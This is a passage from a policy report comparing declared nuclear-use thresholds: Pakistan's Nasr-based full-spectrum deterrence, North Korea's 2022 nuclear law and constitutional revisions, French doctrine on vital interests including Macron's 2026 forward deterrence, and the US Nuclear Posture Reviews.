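Pakistan would probably send Nasr launchers towards the front before its leaders had decided to fire. It reportedly stores its warheads separately from its missiles in peacetime, so crews would also have to fit the warheads. Indian aircraft might then attack the launchers, perhaps without knowing whether they carried nuclear warheads. Pakistani commanders might have to choose between firing the missiles and losing them. Khan warns that the risk of accidental or unauthorised use rises at this stage, because an army at war puts readiness ahead of safety.

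India's declared policy is to retaliate massively if Pakistan uses nuclear weapons against it. Kidwai has promised that Pakistan would respond with a "counter-massive retaliation" at least as severe. An Indian operation to seize a strip of farmland could therefore end in the destruction of cities on both sides. Pakistan wants Indian planners to foresee this escalation and decide not to cross the border.

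### Would Pakistan really do it?

The most obvious objection is that a missile with a 60 km range, fired at Indian troops who had already advanced 50 km, would normally explode in Pakistan. The government would be threatening to kill and irradiate its own citizens to stop an invasion that India had deliberately kept small. That threat is hard to believe, especially in the crowded farming districts along the border.

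The timing of a Nasr strike is also a problem. The Friday Times raises the question of whether Pakistan would fire the missile immediately or only after its conventional forces had suffered setbacks. Firing immediately would be a huge overreaction to a small incursion, but if Pakistan waited, the incursion that Nasr was supposed to prevent would already have happened. The Friday Times also expresses doubt that Nasr could achieve anything that long-range conventional weapons couldn't.

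Noor focuses instead on scale, arguing that a small nuclear strike might halt the Indian advance for a while but would not inflict the unacceptable damage on which deterrence depends. India could absorb the damage and then win diplomatically, because the world would condemn Pakistan for breaking the taboo by using nuclear weapons first. India could also treat the strike as grounds for massive retaliation.

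Tasleem also reports doubts about whether Pakistan has enough nuclear material for a large Nasr force and whether it could protect the launchers from an early Indian attack. She adds that field commanders may need some authority to fire a battlefield weapon, while Pakistan insists on tight central control.

Dalton and Tasleem trace many of these problems to NATO. In the 1960s the alliance adopted flexible response, a strategy of meeting a conventional attack with conventional forces and using nuclear weapons in limited ways if those forces failed. NATO never found a convincing way to keep a limited nuclear war limited, or to defend West Germany with weapons that would devastate it. Dalton and Tasleem argue that Pakistan adopted the strategy along with its contradictions. They find that Pakistan copied NATO's concepts more than its operational arrangements, which casts serious doubt on the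 deterrent's credibility. However, Pakistan's threat is easier to believe than NATO's was in one respect, because Pakistan would be defending its own territory, whereas West Germans had to trust an American president to risk American cities for them.

Pakistani officials reply that critics misunderstand the purpose of Nasr. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2016), an American think tank, they say that Nasr is meant to prevent a limited war, not to fight one, and that any nuclear use on the battlefield would have strategic consequences. Kazmi writes that the missile "poured cold water on Cold Start" by taking away India's confidence that it could control a small war. On this view, Pakistan doesn't have to prove that it would fire. An Indian prime minister who saw even a one-in-twenty chance of nuclear war would have a strong reason not to seize a strip of Punjab.

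Some evidence supports this reply. Kidwai points out that India did not launch Cold Start in its clashes with Pakistan in February 2019 or May 2025, and he says the plan has had a "decent burial". He thinks India has replaced it with a less ambitious strategy of selective strikes. But Nasr may not be the reason. In the same speech, Kidwai mentioned that India has to keep large forces on its long front with China, which leaves fewer for an offensive against Pakistan. India may also prefer air strikes, since they let it punish Pakistan without sending troops across the border.

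So the threat is probably credible enough to make a ground invasion look reckless, even if Pakistan would hesitate to carry it out. It is much less credible against air and missile strikes, because Nasr would have no advancing column to hit.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

India's air and missile strikes in May 2025 exposed this weakness. Tasleem (2026), in *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan*, now calls full-spectrum deterrence a "huge but false" promise because it was supposed to prevent aggression at every level and did not. Kazmi maintains that nuclear deterrence "worked fully" because there was no general war. That standard would be reasonable for a policy of minimum deterrence, but full-spectrum deterrence was also meant to prevent limited attacks like India's.

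In August 2025 Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif announced an Army Rocket Force Command. Mandal reports in *Pakistan establishes rocket force, unveils new missile* that it will operate missiles with conventional warheads. According to The Diplomat (2025), the force answers to army headquarters rather than the National Command Authority, and will be based at a separate site so that it isn't confused with the nuclear forces. The force is still acquiring weapons. Rizvi (2026) reports in *Pakistan's growing strategic capabilities* that it tested the Fatah-IV cruise missile on 6 October 2026.

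Kidwai said in September 2025 that the new command would raise the nuclear threshold by adding a layer between conventional operations and nuclear use (Dawn, *Nuclear arsenal keeps Indian designs in check*, 2025). This is plausible, because a leader who can answer a missile strike with conventional missiles has less reason to consider a nuclear reply. South Asian Voices (2025) argues that the rocket force also reveals part of the hidden threshold. If Pakistan plans to respond in kind to Indian missile attacks on military bases and alleged militant sites, those attacks are presumably not enough to trigger nuclear use.

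*Pakistan Army Rocket Force Command Signals A Doctrinal Shift* (2026), from the Indian army think tank CLAWS, argues that Pakistan needed a new strategy because its old one had failed. Kazmi rejects any suggestion that Pakistan is relying less on nuclear weapons. He describes the rocket force as a conventional layer beneath the nuclear one and writes that Pakistan has "no requirement to overexplain its thresholds".

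Pakistan has also reorganised the management of its nuclear weapons. In July 2026 Sharif appointed General Aamer Raza to lead a National Strategic Command, according to The Express Tribune's *PM promotes Gen Aamer Raza to four-star rank* (2026). Astro Awani's *Pakistan namakan panglima Markas Strategik Nasional baharu* (2026) reports that Raza is the first commander of this new body, which oversees the nuclear weapons. Kidwai's position as the main interpreter of the thresholds is also less secure. By June 2026 Lieutenant General Mazhar Jamil was speaking as adviser to the National Command Authority. He promised a "decisive and comprehensive response" to any future Indian attack, according to a press release from CISS (2026), a think tank in Islamabad. That wording is even vaguer than Kidwai's list.

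The rocket force could also make a nuclear crisis more likely. According to South Asian Voices, the next conflict is likely to begin with wider strikes and escalate faster, because both countries now have more conventional missiles and seem willing to use them. Tasleem adds that India could mistake a conventional launch for the start of a nuclear attack. Kidwai's second threshold, the destruction of a large part of the army or air force, has no exception for damage by conventional missiles. Even if a single strike on an airbase is now clearly below Pakistan's threshold, a week of such strikes might not be.

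## What does North Korea's 2022 law allow?

Unlike Pakistan, North Korea has published its nuclear thresholds in a law. The Supreme People's Assembly, a rubber-stamp parliament, passed the law on nuclear forces policy on 8 September 2022. The law lists five conditions for using nuclear weapons, none of which requires an enemy to have used them first.

Before the 2022 law, North Korea had promised that it would "never use nuclear weapons first". Its Foreign Ministry made the promise in October 2006, shortly before the country's first nuclear test, as Kurata recounts in *Formation and Evolution of Kim Jong Un's "Nuclear Doctrine"*. The government repeated the promise in January 2016, but only on the condition that hostile forces did not encroach on the country's sovereignty.

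### The five conditions

In CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, the conditions are roughly as follows:

1. An attack with nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction has happened or is imminent.
2. An attack of any kind, nuclear or not, on the country's leadership or nuclear command has happened or is imminent.
3. A deadly military attack on important strategic targets has happened or is imminent.
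4. During a war, North Korea has an unavoidable operational need to stop the war from expanding or to seize the initiative.
5. Some other situation causes a catastrophic crisis for the existence of the state and the safety of the people.

Kim Jong Un judges whether any of the five conditions has been met. The law puts the nuclear forces under his "monolithic command" and gives him every decision about their use. His judgment matters most in deciding whether an attack is "imminent". Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS) quotes the official English text of the first condition, which applies when an attack "was launched or drew near is judged". The condition therefore depends on what Pyongyang believes, even if no one is about to attack. Russia's condition on ballistic missiles requires reliable data that they are on their way, but North Korea's law sets no such standard of evidence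 and doesn't specify whether "imminent" means minutes or weeks.

The law would allow Kim to use nuclear weapons first if he decided that a joint exercise in South Korea, with American bombers and an aircraft carrier, was cover for a real attack, even if he was wrong. *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022) reports that the United States and South Korea have simulated strikes on the North Korean leadership in such exercises.

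The first condition otherwise resembles Russia's condition on weapons of mass destruction. It sets no minimum scale, so a small chemical attack could qualify.

The second condition protects a few people and an organisation rather than the country. It sets no minimum level of harm, so one conventional missile aimed at Kim's residence would meet it. Asia Business Daily's *Tensions on the Korean Peninsula Escalate to 'Gangdaegang' Level from Now On* points out that signs of a coming operation to kill him would too. NIDS sees this right to pre-empt as the main difference from Russia's doctrine, which also covers non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command but does not declare such a right.

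The third condition is narrower about the means of attack, which must be military, so sanctions don't qualify. The attack must also be serious enough to be "fatal", the word used in the official English version. But the law does not define "important strategic objects". Missile bases and nuclear plants surely count, and Kim could argue that a large dam or the main power station does too.

The fourth condition is unusual because it is triggered by a military need rather than an enemy action. A war must already be under way or breaking out, but it does not have to threaten the state. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea's Kim Jong Un vows to never give up nuclear weapons* quotes the phrase "preventing the expansion and protraction of a war". A stalemate or the approach of American reinforcements could meet that test. The condition also has no exception for a war that North Korea started.

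The fifth condition does not mention an attack, and it leaves open who or what caused the crisis and by what means. APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, by Jun Bong-geun of South Korea's diplomatic academy, concludes that North Korea could use nuclear weapons to save the regime even in a crisis with internal political or economic causes. Because the condition does not mention an attack, it is also the one most likely to extend to a rival's AI breakthrough.

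However, the fifth condition sets a much higher bar for severity than the other four. The crisis must be catastrophic, and in Asia Business Daily's translation it must create "an unavoidable situation where nuclear weapons must be used in response". A famine or a palace coup could threaten the regime, but it is hard to see what target Kim could strike to end either one. The condition also lacks the word "imminent", so, read literally, it requires a crisis that already exists. Elsewhere, the law describes nuclear weapons as a last means of dealing with outside aggression, which suggests that its drafters were thinking of foreign enemies. Kim could still blame a domestic crisis on Washington or Seoul.

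### How the 2013 law differed

The 2022 law replaced a shorter one from April 2013. CSIS and Jun both compare the two.

| Subject | 2013 law | 2022 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for having the weapons | American hostility and nuclear threats left no choice | No justification |
| When North Korea may use them | To repel an invasion or attack by a hostile nuclear state, and to retaliate | Five conditions |
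| Imminent attacks | Not mentioned | Enough under three of the conditions |
| Non-nuclear states | Exempt, unless they join a nuclear state in attacking | Same |
| Who gives the order | Kim, as supreme commander of the army | Kim, as president of state affairs, with a command body to assist him |
| Danger to the command system | Not mentioned | Automatic nuclear attack |
| Nuclear disarmament | A clause on it | No clause |

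CSIS describes the 2022 law as a marked departure that lowered the threshold for nuclear use, while Davenport writes that the central tenets of the strategy have not changed since 2013. Both are partly right. The 2013 law already allowed first use, because it let North Korea use nuclear weapons to repel an invasion by a nuclear state, including a conventional invasion by the United States. South Korea's exemption gave it little protection, since it would almost certainly fight alongside the United States and so lose the exemption.

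The 2013 law allowed North Korea to use nuclear weapons only in response to an invasion or attack. The 2022 law lets Kim use them if he expects an attack, if a need arises during a war, or in a crisis that involves no attacker. It also requires the nuclear forces to be ready to launch "in any conditions and circumstances". Jun thinks this demands a higher state of alert than most small and medium nuclear powers maintain, and he doubts that North Korea's safety systems are good enough for it.

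### The automatic attack

Article 3 orders that "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the nuclear command system (Smith, 2022, *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law*). This provision requires nuclear use, whereas the five conditions only permit it. It does not mention Kim's death, so a failed attack on a bunker might count if it endangered the command system, and perhaps a cyberattack that cut Kim off from his missiles.

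The law's word "automatically" refers to a plan decided in advance and probably does not mean that a computer would fire the missiles. Ankit Panda, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told Smith that he expected the plan to rely on people. For example, a senior party official might confirm that Kim had died during a war, and that confirmation would release the weapons. The Soviet Union built a technical system called Dead Hand for the same purpose, but Panda thought a North Korean version was unlikely for now.

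North Korea's leaders have good reason to fear an attack of this kind, which strategists call decapitation. South Korea's military has a plan called Kill Chain for pre-emptive strikes on the North's missiles, and possibly its leaders, if a North Korean attack seems imminent. It also has a plan to strike the leadership in retaliation. In 2017 the Trump administration privately reviewed and updated American plans for a decapitation strike, according to a book by the journalist Bob Woodward that Smith cites. In April 2022 South Korea's defence minister said publicly that his forces could accurately hit launch sites if they saw clear signs of a launch. Kim mentioned Kill Chain by name in his speech on the new law.

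In 19FortyFive's *North Korea Showcases to the World Its Dangerous Nuclear Weapons Strategy*, Panda explains that if one man holds all authority, an enemy may hope to disable the whole arsenal by killing him, and the automatic attack provision is meant to remove that hope. The provision doesn't have to be certain to work, since an American president who thought it might work would have to expect nuclear retaliation.

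The danger is that each side now plans to shoot first when the other seems about to. South Korean officers might see North Korean crews moving missiles out of their shelters and prepare Kill Chain strikes. North Korean officers might notice this and report that an attack on the leadership is imminent, which would meet the law's second condition. Both sides would then have a reason to hurry, even if both had acted defensively until then. A communications link that broke during a conventional war could also look like an attempt to cut off the leadership.

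The Iran war of 2026 has made decapitation a more immediate worry, after an Israeli strike killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. But Bennett (2026) notes in *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat* that the Iranian government survived, even though the United States had excellent intelligence and hit roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. He expects American intelligence on Kim's whereabouts to be worse.

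### From the law to the constitution

In September 2023 the assembly wrote the nuclear policy into the constitution. The amendment commits the state to developing nuclear weapons to protect its "rights to existence" and to "deter war" (Choi and Shin, 2023, *North Korea passes constitutional amendment to enshrine policy on nuclear weapon development*). The amendment made the programme harder to give up in negotiations but added no new condition for using the weapons.

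The assembly revised the constitution again in March 2026, but North Korea did not post the full text online until November (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers*). The new Article 89 explicitly gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, who is Kim. Under the same article, he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state's nuclear command organisation, as translated in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026).

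The institute treats this as a new development and suggests that North Korea is spreading its weapons over more launchers in more remote places, where crews could lose contact with Kim during a war. *Quick Take* (2026), from 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, says it is highly probable that the article only makes existing plans public. That seems the better explanation, because an automatic attack after Kim's death already required somebody else to carry it out. The article may still widen his options. The 2022 provision applies only if an attack endangers the command system, while Article 89, as translated, lets Kim hand over authority without such an attack. More officers could then start a nuclear war, including by mistake.

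In May 2026, Fox News' *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* repeated a claim in *The Telegraph* that the constitution now requires nuclear retaliation if anyone assassinates Kim. Article 89 of the constitution contains only the permission to delegate. Free Press Journal's *North Korea revises nuclear doctrine* quotes the supposedly new rule but attributes it to Article 3 of the nuclear policy law, and the wording is almost identical to what Smith quoted in 2022.

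The earlier preamble, translated in *DPRK Constitution 2019 EN* (2024), credits Kim's father with turning the country into "a nuclear state". The revised preamble, which Pyongyang Examiner translated in *Constitution of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (2026)*, does not mention nuclear weapons. The phrase was probably removed because the drafters cut most references to Kim's father and grandfather. Its removal is not a sign of restraint, and in the same month Kim told the assembly that he would make the country's nuclear status irreversible.

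### A war plan or a deterrent?

Many analysts in Seoul and Washington read the law as a usable plan for fighting a war. *DPRK's Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy*, from IFANS, a South Korean government institute, argues that nuclear weapons used to be North Korea's last resort and that the law allows it to use them first in a conventional war. CSIS thinks the law signals that North Korea intends to use small nuclear weapons early against South Korea and the American forces there, partly to keep the United States from joining the fight.

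North Korea's armed forces have held realistic drills for tactical nuclear strikes on South Korean airbases, ports and command posts, according to Han's *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (2026). Han estimates that the country has 60 to 100 nuclear weapons and can produce another 7 to 18 a year. He writes that the short-range missiles would be for targets in South Korea, and the intercontinental ones would make an American president hesitate to intervene. The Atlantic Council's *Preparing for and countering limited nuclear attacks in East Asia* (2026) predicts that the risk of a limited North Korean nuclear attack will grow over the coming decade.

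Panda reads the law mainly as a deterrent. He sees a maturing nuclear power explaining its policy, much as American administrations do in their nuclear posture reviews. The 2022 law keeps the two purposes of the 2013 law, to deter war and to repel an invasion if deterrence fails. Alexander Vorontsov, a Korea specialist at the Russian Academy of Sciences, is more sympathetic. He argues that several provisions respond directly to South Korean talk of pre-emptive strikes, and he quotes the law's stated aim of preventing misjudgement between nuclear states. He does not mention that South Korea developed Kill Chain because of the North's growing nuclear programme.

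The deterrent reading explains the second condition and the automatic attack well. A weak state that expects its enemies to attack its leaders and missiles first has good reason to warn them off, and to use its weapons before it loses them. The fourth condition fits this reading less well. A government that wanted only to survive would not need a right to use nuclear weapons to seize the initiative, though it might fear that any long war against a stronger alliance would destroy it.

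Under either reading, Kim may use nuclear weapons early. A leader who expects to lose a conventional war, and his missiles in its first days, has to plan to use them soon, whether he sees himself as attacking or defending. The readings differ more on how to prevent that. If Kim mostly fears decapitation, Washington and Seoul could lower the risk by giving up exercises and threats aimed at him. If he also sees nuclear weapons as a way to win a war he might start, that restraint would help much less.

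Davenport doubts that the law, passed by a largely symbolic parliament, would stop Pyongyang from changing its policy when circumstances required. But the law carries more weight as a warning than Medvedev's article or Kidwai's list, because Kim presented it himself, and he is the one who can order a launch.

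## What are France's vital interests?

French presidents set out nuclear doctrine in speeches, not in a law like North Korea's or a list of conditions like Russia's. Each of the eight presidents since 1959 has given at least one such speech, according to IRSEM (2020), the defence ministry's research institute. The ministry's June 2026 brochure, *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, calls the latest presidential speech the "sole reference" on nuclear doctrine. The threshold for nuclear use in these speeches is an attack on France's "vital interests", which no president has fully defined.

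### From de Gaulle to Macron

Charles de Gaulle announced a French nuclear force in November 1959, before the country had tested a bomb. He thought France could no longer rely on the United States to risk a nuclear war on its behalf once the Soviet Union could match American nuclear forces, according to Fried's *What Has Really Changed in French Nuclear Doctrine*, published by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank.

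France's 1972 defence white paper already described the limit of the country's vital interests as "necessarily vague", because France lived in a web of interests that extended beyond its borders. *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, adds that French planners assumed a Soviet attack on West Germany, Belgium or the Netherlands could affect those interests, since the advance would soon threaten France itself.

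Jacques Chirac gave the fullest description of France's vital interests in a January 2006 speech, *Our concept for the use of nuclear weapons remains unchanged* (Chirac, 2006). He said their core was the integrity of French territory, the protection of the population and "the free exercise of our sovereignty". He added that vital interests "are not limited to these", and mentioned strategic supplies and the defence of allied countries. He said a president would have to assess any "unbearable" aggression, threat or blackmail against such interests, and might then conclude that it fell within the scope of vital interests. This is more conditional than the Arms Control Association's report that France's vital interests now included strategic supplies and allied defence. Chirac also warned leaders who used terrorism against France that the response might not be conventional.

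François Hollande gave a shorter list of core interests in a February 2015 speech, which the presidency published as *Discours sur la dissuasion nucléaire* (2015). He kept territory and population but left out sovereignty and supplies. He set no limit on the means of attack, saying that nuclear deterrence protected France's vital interests from any aggression by a state, wherever it came from and whatever its form. He also asked who could believe that an aggression threatening Europe's survival would have no consequences, but he made no commitment on Europe.

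Emmanuel Macron was more direct in February 2020, when he said that "French vital interests now have a European dimension". He invited other European countries to discuss it. According to ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank, little came of the offer, partly because the Covid-19 pandemic began a few weeks later.

His second nuclear speech, on 2 March 2026 at the Île Longue submarine base, sets out the current doctrine. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République*, Macron (2026) said that France had deliberately never stated its vital interests precisely. He said they include mainland and overseas territory but extend beyond the national borders. Like Hollande, he then used questions, asking whether the survival of France's closest partners could be at stake without affecting its vital interests. He plainly meant the answer to be no, but by asking rather than promising,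 he left future presidents freer.

### How France would use nuclear weapons

The president alone decides whether an adversary has attacked France's vital interests and whether to order a launch. Allies have no vote on either decision. The prime minister must ensure that the nuclear forces are always available and that nobody can use them against the president's instructions.

In a crisis the president could first send signals that the adversary would see. The Ministère des Armées describes the steps for the air force: holding the Rafale fighters ready on the ground, moving them to nuclear bases, fitting the nuclear missiles, and ordering take-off. The president can recall the aircraft at any point before giving the order to strike.

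If a hostile state misjudged where France's vital interests lay and attacked anyway, the president could order a nuclear warning. This is a single nuclear strike against that state, meant to show that the conflict has changed in nature and to make the attacker stop. France does not disclose the target or the size of the explosion. The warning is optional and "non-renewable", which means that France would not give a second warning.

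If the attacker carried on, France's next step would be a far larger strike. Macron said no state, however vast, would recover from it. He also said a single French submarine carries nearly a thousand times the power of the first nuclear bombs.

Suppose a Russian army, using only conventional weapons, overran Poland and kept advancing through Germany. A French president might decide that this endangered France's vital interests and order the warning. The doctrine has no nuclear step between that warning and a massive strike, so if the army still kept coming, the president would have to either back down or order the strike, which would probably bring Russian retaliation on French cities.

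American analysts often criticise this lack of flexibility, according to *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen* (Fayet, 2026), written for Ifri, a French think tank. The French answer goes back to General André Beaufre, one of the strategists behind the original doctrine. According to Fried, Beaufre concluded that a middle power could not match a superpower at every level of escalation and should not try. It only had to ensure that any aggressor faced a risk that was unacceptable and impossible to calculate.

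### Self-defence, but no promise about going first

French officials call the doctrine strictly defensive. The Ministère des Armées writes that France would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances of self-defence", and never to conquer, coerce or consolidate a military advantage. Macron also rejected the idea of a nuclear battle and promised not to return to the tactical nuclear weapons that France gave up after the Cold War. Pakistan, by contrast, has the Nasr missile, which is meant for use against an advancing column of troops.

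France has not made a no-first-use pledge, and none of this amounts to one. In the French view, a nuclear reply to a conventional invasion could be self-defense even though it would be first use. Such a pledge would forbid the nuclear warning against an attacker who has not yet used nuclear weapons, which is the case the warning suits best. A pledge would also undercut the arsenal's original purpose. General Pierre Gallois, another early strategist, saw the arsenal as a way for a weak state to deter a strong one.

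Hollande promised that France would not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the NPT that respect their obligations on weapons of mass destruction. The threshold therefore matters mainly for nuclear-armed states and for countries that break those obligations. The exemption may not be absolute, because Hollande also said that an earlier French assurance, from 1995, did not reduce the country's right to self-defence.

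### What changed in March 2026

Macron's main announcement was "forward deterrence" (*dissuasion avancée*), a programme of nuclear cooperation with other European countries. He named Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark, and by June the ministry had added Norway. Partners can take part in French nuclear exercises and support them with conventional forces. In some circumstances France could also send parts of its strategic air force to their territory, which would make the aircraft harder to destroy.

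Fayet writes that France might send a nuclear-armed Rafale to an ally during a crisis but does not plan to store warheads there permanently. Several newspapers reported that France would station nuclear weapons abroad, which she calls a misreading.

The partners have no share in the decision to use nuclear weapons, in planning or in defining vital interests. They also get no guarantee, because Macron argued that a rigid one would be unwise, lowering the nuclear threshold and reducing adversaries' uncertainty. Joining the list of partners therefore gave Poland no guarantee that Finland, which is not on it, lacks. France might also defend countries that are not partners. In the French Ministry for the Armed Forces' interview *Time for Strategic Clarity*, defence minister Catherine Vautrin said that the European dimension of France's vital interests should not be limited to the eight partner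 countries.

Macron also ordered more warheads. CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech* calls this the first increase since 1992 and puts the existing stockpile at about 290. He did not say how many he wanted, and France will no longer publish the total. He gave several reasons, including better missile defences in rival countries and the possibility that adversaries might act together, but these support a larger strike rather than an earlier one.

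Two changes of wording attracted attention. The first was the mention of overseas territories. Fayet connects it to Chinese threats to some of them, such as New Caledonia in the Pacific, and to the dispute over Denmark's sovereignty in Greenland. She writes in her French paper that earlier speeches did not mention these territories, but in her March article in English, Ifri's *France has a new nuclear doctrine of ‘forward deterrence’ for Europe*, she calls the mention a "return". The legal difference is small, since Chirac and Hollande had both named the integrity of French territory as a vital interest, and the overseas territories are part of France. But an adversary would now find it harder to claim it thought they were exempt.

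The other was the disappearance of "unacceptable damages", which presidents had used for what France would inflict on an aggressor. Vautrin and the ministry's brochure still use "unacceptable damage", so Macron may just have wanted a more vivid phrase. He also dropped the usual description of targets as "centres of power", which Hollande had explained as political, economic and military nerve centres. Fayet suggests that France may have widened its list of targets. Both phrases, though, describe the punishment and not the act that would trigger it.

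A third omission matters more for the threshold for nuclear use. Fried, drawing on the French nuclear specialist Bruno Tertrais, points out that Macron did not use the standard phrase "extreme circumstances of self-defence". It would be a mistake to read much into this, because Macron referred to "extreme circumstances" and to the doctrine's "strictly defensive" character, and the ministry printed the full phrase three months later.

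### Lower, wider or only vaguer?

Specialists mostly agree that Macron did not overturn the doctrine, but they differ on what he did to the threshold. Fayet thinks the doctrine's principles have not changed since 1972. France still defends its own vital interests, not its allies' interests as such, though an attack elsewhere in Europe might affect France's vital interests. Chatham House calls the speech a "strategic clarification" rather than a revolution.

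CSIS sees a larger shift, because France now considers its allies' interests when weighing its own. It argues that France aims to raise the nuclear threshold as high as possible by giving Europe enough conventional strength to stop an attack earlier. Fried thinks the area France might defend has grown and its thresholds have become less clear, while France keeps full control. Marc Finaud, of the French disarmament group IDN, is the most critical and sees a greater risk of nuclear use.

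Macron's wording suggests a wider and vaguer definition of vital interests more than a lower threshold for nuclear use. He spoke of the survival of France's closest partners and of an "extreme threat" in Europe, so the harm still has to be very grave. A raid on an Estonian border town would not meet that description. The definition covers a wider area than in the Cold War, when Poland belonged to the opposing alliance and French planners worried about West Germany. It is vaguer because Macron did not say which countries are the closest partners, or whether a threat to the survival of just one would be enough.

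Most of the conventional forces that would raise the threshold do not exist yet. Fayet notes that the European project for long-range missiles, launched in 2024, has not moved past letters of intent and planning groups, and that a Franco-German early-warning system has barely begun. Forward deterrence could even lower the threshold if French nuclear-capable aircraft were at a Polish airbase during a crisis. A Russian missile attack on the base would hit part of France's nuclear force, and the French president might treat that as an attack on vital interests even if it did Poland little harm.

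The vagueness is also a drawback for the allies. Fried writes that Poland and the Baltic states have no more tangible a guarantee than before the speech. They also can't be sure the doctrine will last, because France elects a new president in 2027.

### AI, cyberattacks and conventional missiles

Macron did not mention artificial intelligence or cyberattacks at Île Longue. He came closest in a passage on civilian nuclear power, which he said could help meet the "voracious needs" of new technologies. He also said that adversaries were deploying new technologies and weapons, but he was arguing for long-range conventional missiles.

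He did discuss two non-nuclear military developments. He wanted more warheads to counter better missile defences. He also warned that Europe might one day face the kind of missile salvoes that had recently struck nuclear-armed states. He wanted early warning, air defences and conventional weapons that could strike deep in enemy territory, so that France could manage such a conflict before it became nuclear.

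In 2015, Hollande listed the cyberattack on the film company Sony, the crisis in Ukraine and the rise of Islamic State as examples of how the world could surprise France, but he did not suggest a nuclear response. Fried thinks the doctrine is weak in this area because it has no credible answer to cyberattacks, sabotage or election interference.

Even so, French doctrine does not exclude a nuclear response to a cyberattack. Russia's conventional threshold requires an attacker to use conventional weapons, whereas the Ministère des Armées refers to any "aggression or threat of aggression" by a state against France's vital interests, whatever its form. A cyberattack that only stole files would fall far short, but one that left the country without power or water for weeks might qualify if the president judged that it threatened the nation's survival. A speaker at a 2014 hearing of the Assemblée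 nationale, the lower house of parliament, said it was an open question whether a threat from conventional missiles could affect vital interests, and that only the president could answer it.

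## What do the United States, Britain, China and India say about new non-nuclear weapons?

France leaves it to its president to judge whether a new weapon warrants a nuclear response. The United States and Britain have published clauses that leave open a nuclear response to non-nuclear weapons that nobody has yet built or fully understands. China and India have promised not to use nuclear weapons first, although India makes an exception for chemical and biological attacks.

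### The American reviews of 2010, 2018 and 2022

The Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations each published a Nuclear Posture Review, a Pentagon document that sets out American nuclear policy, including the stated conditions for using nuclear weapons. All three reviews allowed the United States to use nuclear weapons first against some non-nuclear attacks.

| Review | Non-nuclear attacks that might bring a nuclear response | Promise to non-nuclear NPT members that keep their obligations |
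|---|---|---|
| 2010 | A "narrow range" of conventional, chemical or biological cases | No nuclear use, unless the biological threat grows enough to change this |
| 2018 | "Significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" | No nuclear use, unless new non-nuclear technologies change this |
| 2022 | A "narrow range" of attacks with "strategic effect" | No nuclear use, with no reservation |

The Obama administration wanted to give nuclear weapons a smaller role. It promised not to use them against non-nuclear members of the NPT that kept their non-proliferation obligations, even if one of those countries attacked with chemical or biological weapons. The United States would answer such an attack with conventional forces. But because biotechnology was advancing fast, the administration reserved the right to adjust the promise if biological weapons became more dangerous.

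The first Trump administration's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2018) extended this reservation to "non-nuclear strategic attack technologies" of every kind. It also said that the "extreme circumstances" in which the United States might use nuclear weapons could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", such as those on civilians, infrastructure, nuclear forces, their command systems or the sensors that warn of a launch. The list is explicitly incomplete. A cyberattack that blinded American early-warning satellites might qualify even if it killed no one, much as an attack on Russia's launch-command network might meet Russia's condition on critical infrastructure.

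General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the idea was already in the 2010 review, but "we just didn't say what we meant", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Posture Review Calls for Changes to Nuclear Arsenal*. He was partly right. The Obama administration had left open a nuclear response to a conventional, chemical or biological attack by a nuclear-armed state. But its declared policy did not mention attacks on infrastructure or warning systems, and its reservation covered only biological weapons.

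Biden wrote in 2020 that the sole purpose of American nuclear weapons should be to deter nuclear attack and, if necessary, to retaliate against one. His administration did not adopt that policy. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* concluded that a sole-purpose declaration or a no-first-use pledge would bring "an unacceptable level of risk", because competitors were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic damage and some allies were particularly vulnerable to them. The administration kept a sole-purpose declaration as a goal and took from the 2010 review the milder statement that deterring nuclear attack is the "fundamental role" of the arsenal, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Biden Administration's Nuclear Posture Review* notes.

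The 2022 wording is more restrained than Trump's, with no list of examples and no reservation on the promise to non-nuclear states. But officials chose not to define a "strategic" attack. Richard Johnson, a Pentagon official who helped present the review, confirmed the omission, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Officials Explain Biden's Shift on Nuclear Policy*. The Federation of American Scientists' *The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review* concludes that the United States could still use nuclear weapons against the full spectrum of threats. That overstates the policy a little, since the attack must have a strategic effect, but nobody outside the government can tell how narrow the "narrow range" is.

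In all three reviews, the trigger for nuclear use is an attack, not a rival's possession of a new weapon. In 2018 the Pentagon considered "unanticipated technological breakthroughs", including ones that would leave American nuclear forces or their command systems highly vulnerable. Its main answer was to keep those forces flexible enough to adapt. It added that such a breakthrough would dramatically affect nuclear policy, so a future president might change the threshold for nuclear use, but the 2018 text does not make the breakthrough itself grounds for using nuclear weapons.

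### What the second Trump administration has said

Since January 2025, the Trump administration has published very little about when it would use nuclear weapons. The nuclear passage of the November 2025 National Security Strategy, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book, calls for the world's "most robust, credible, and modern nuclear deterrent" but gives no conditions for using it. The 2026 National Defense Strategy was "relatively light on details" about nuclear posture, according to CSIS's *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control*.

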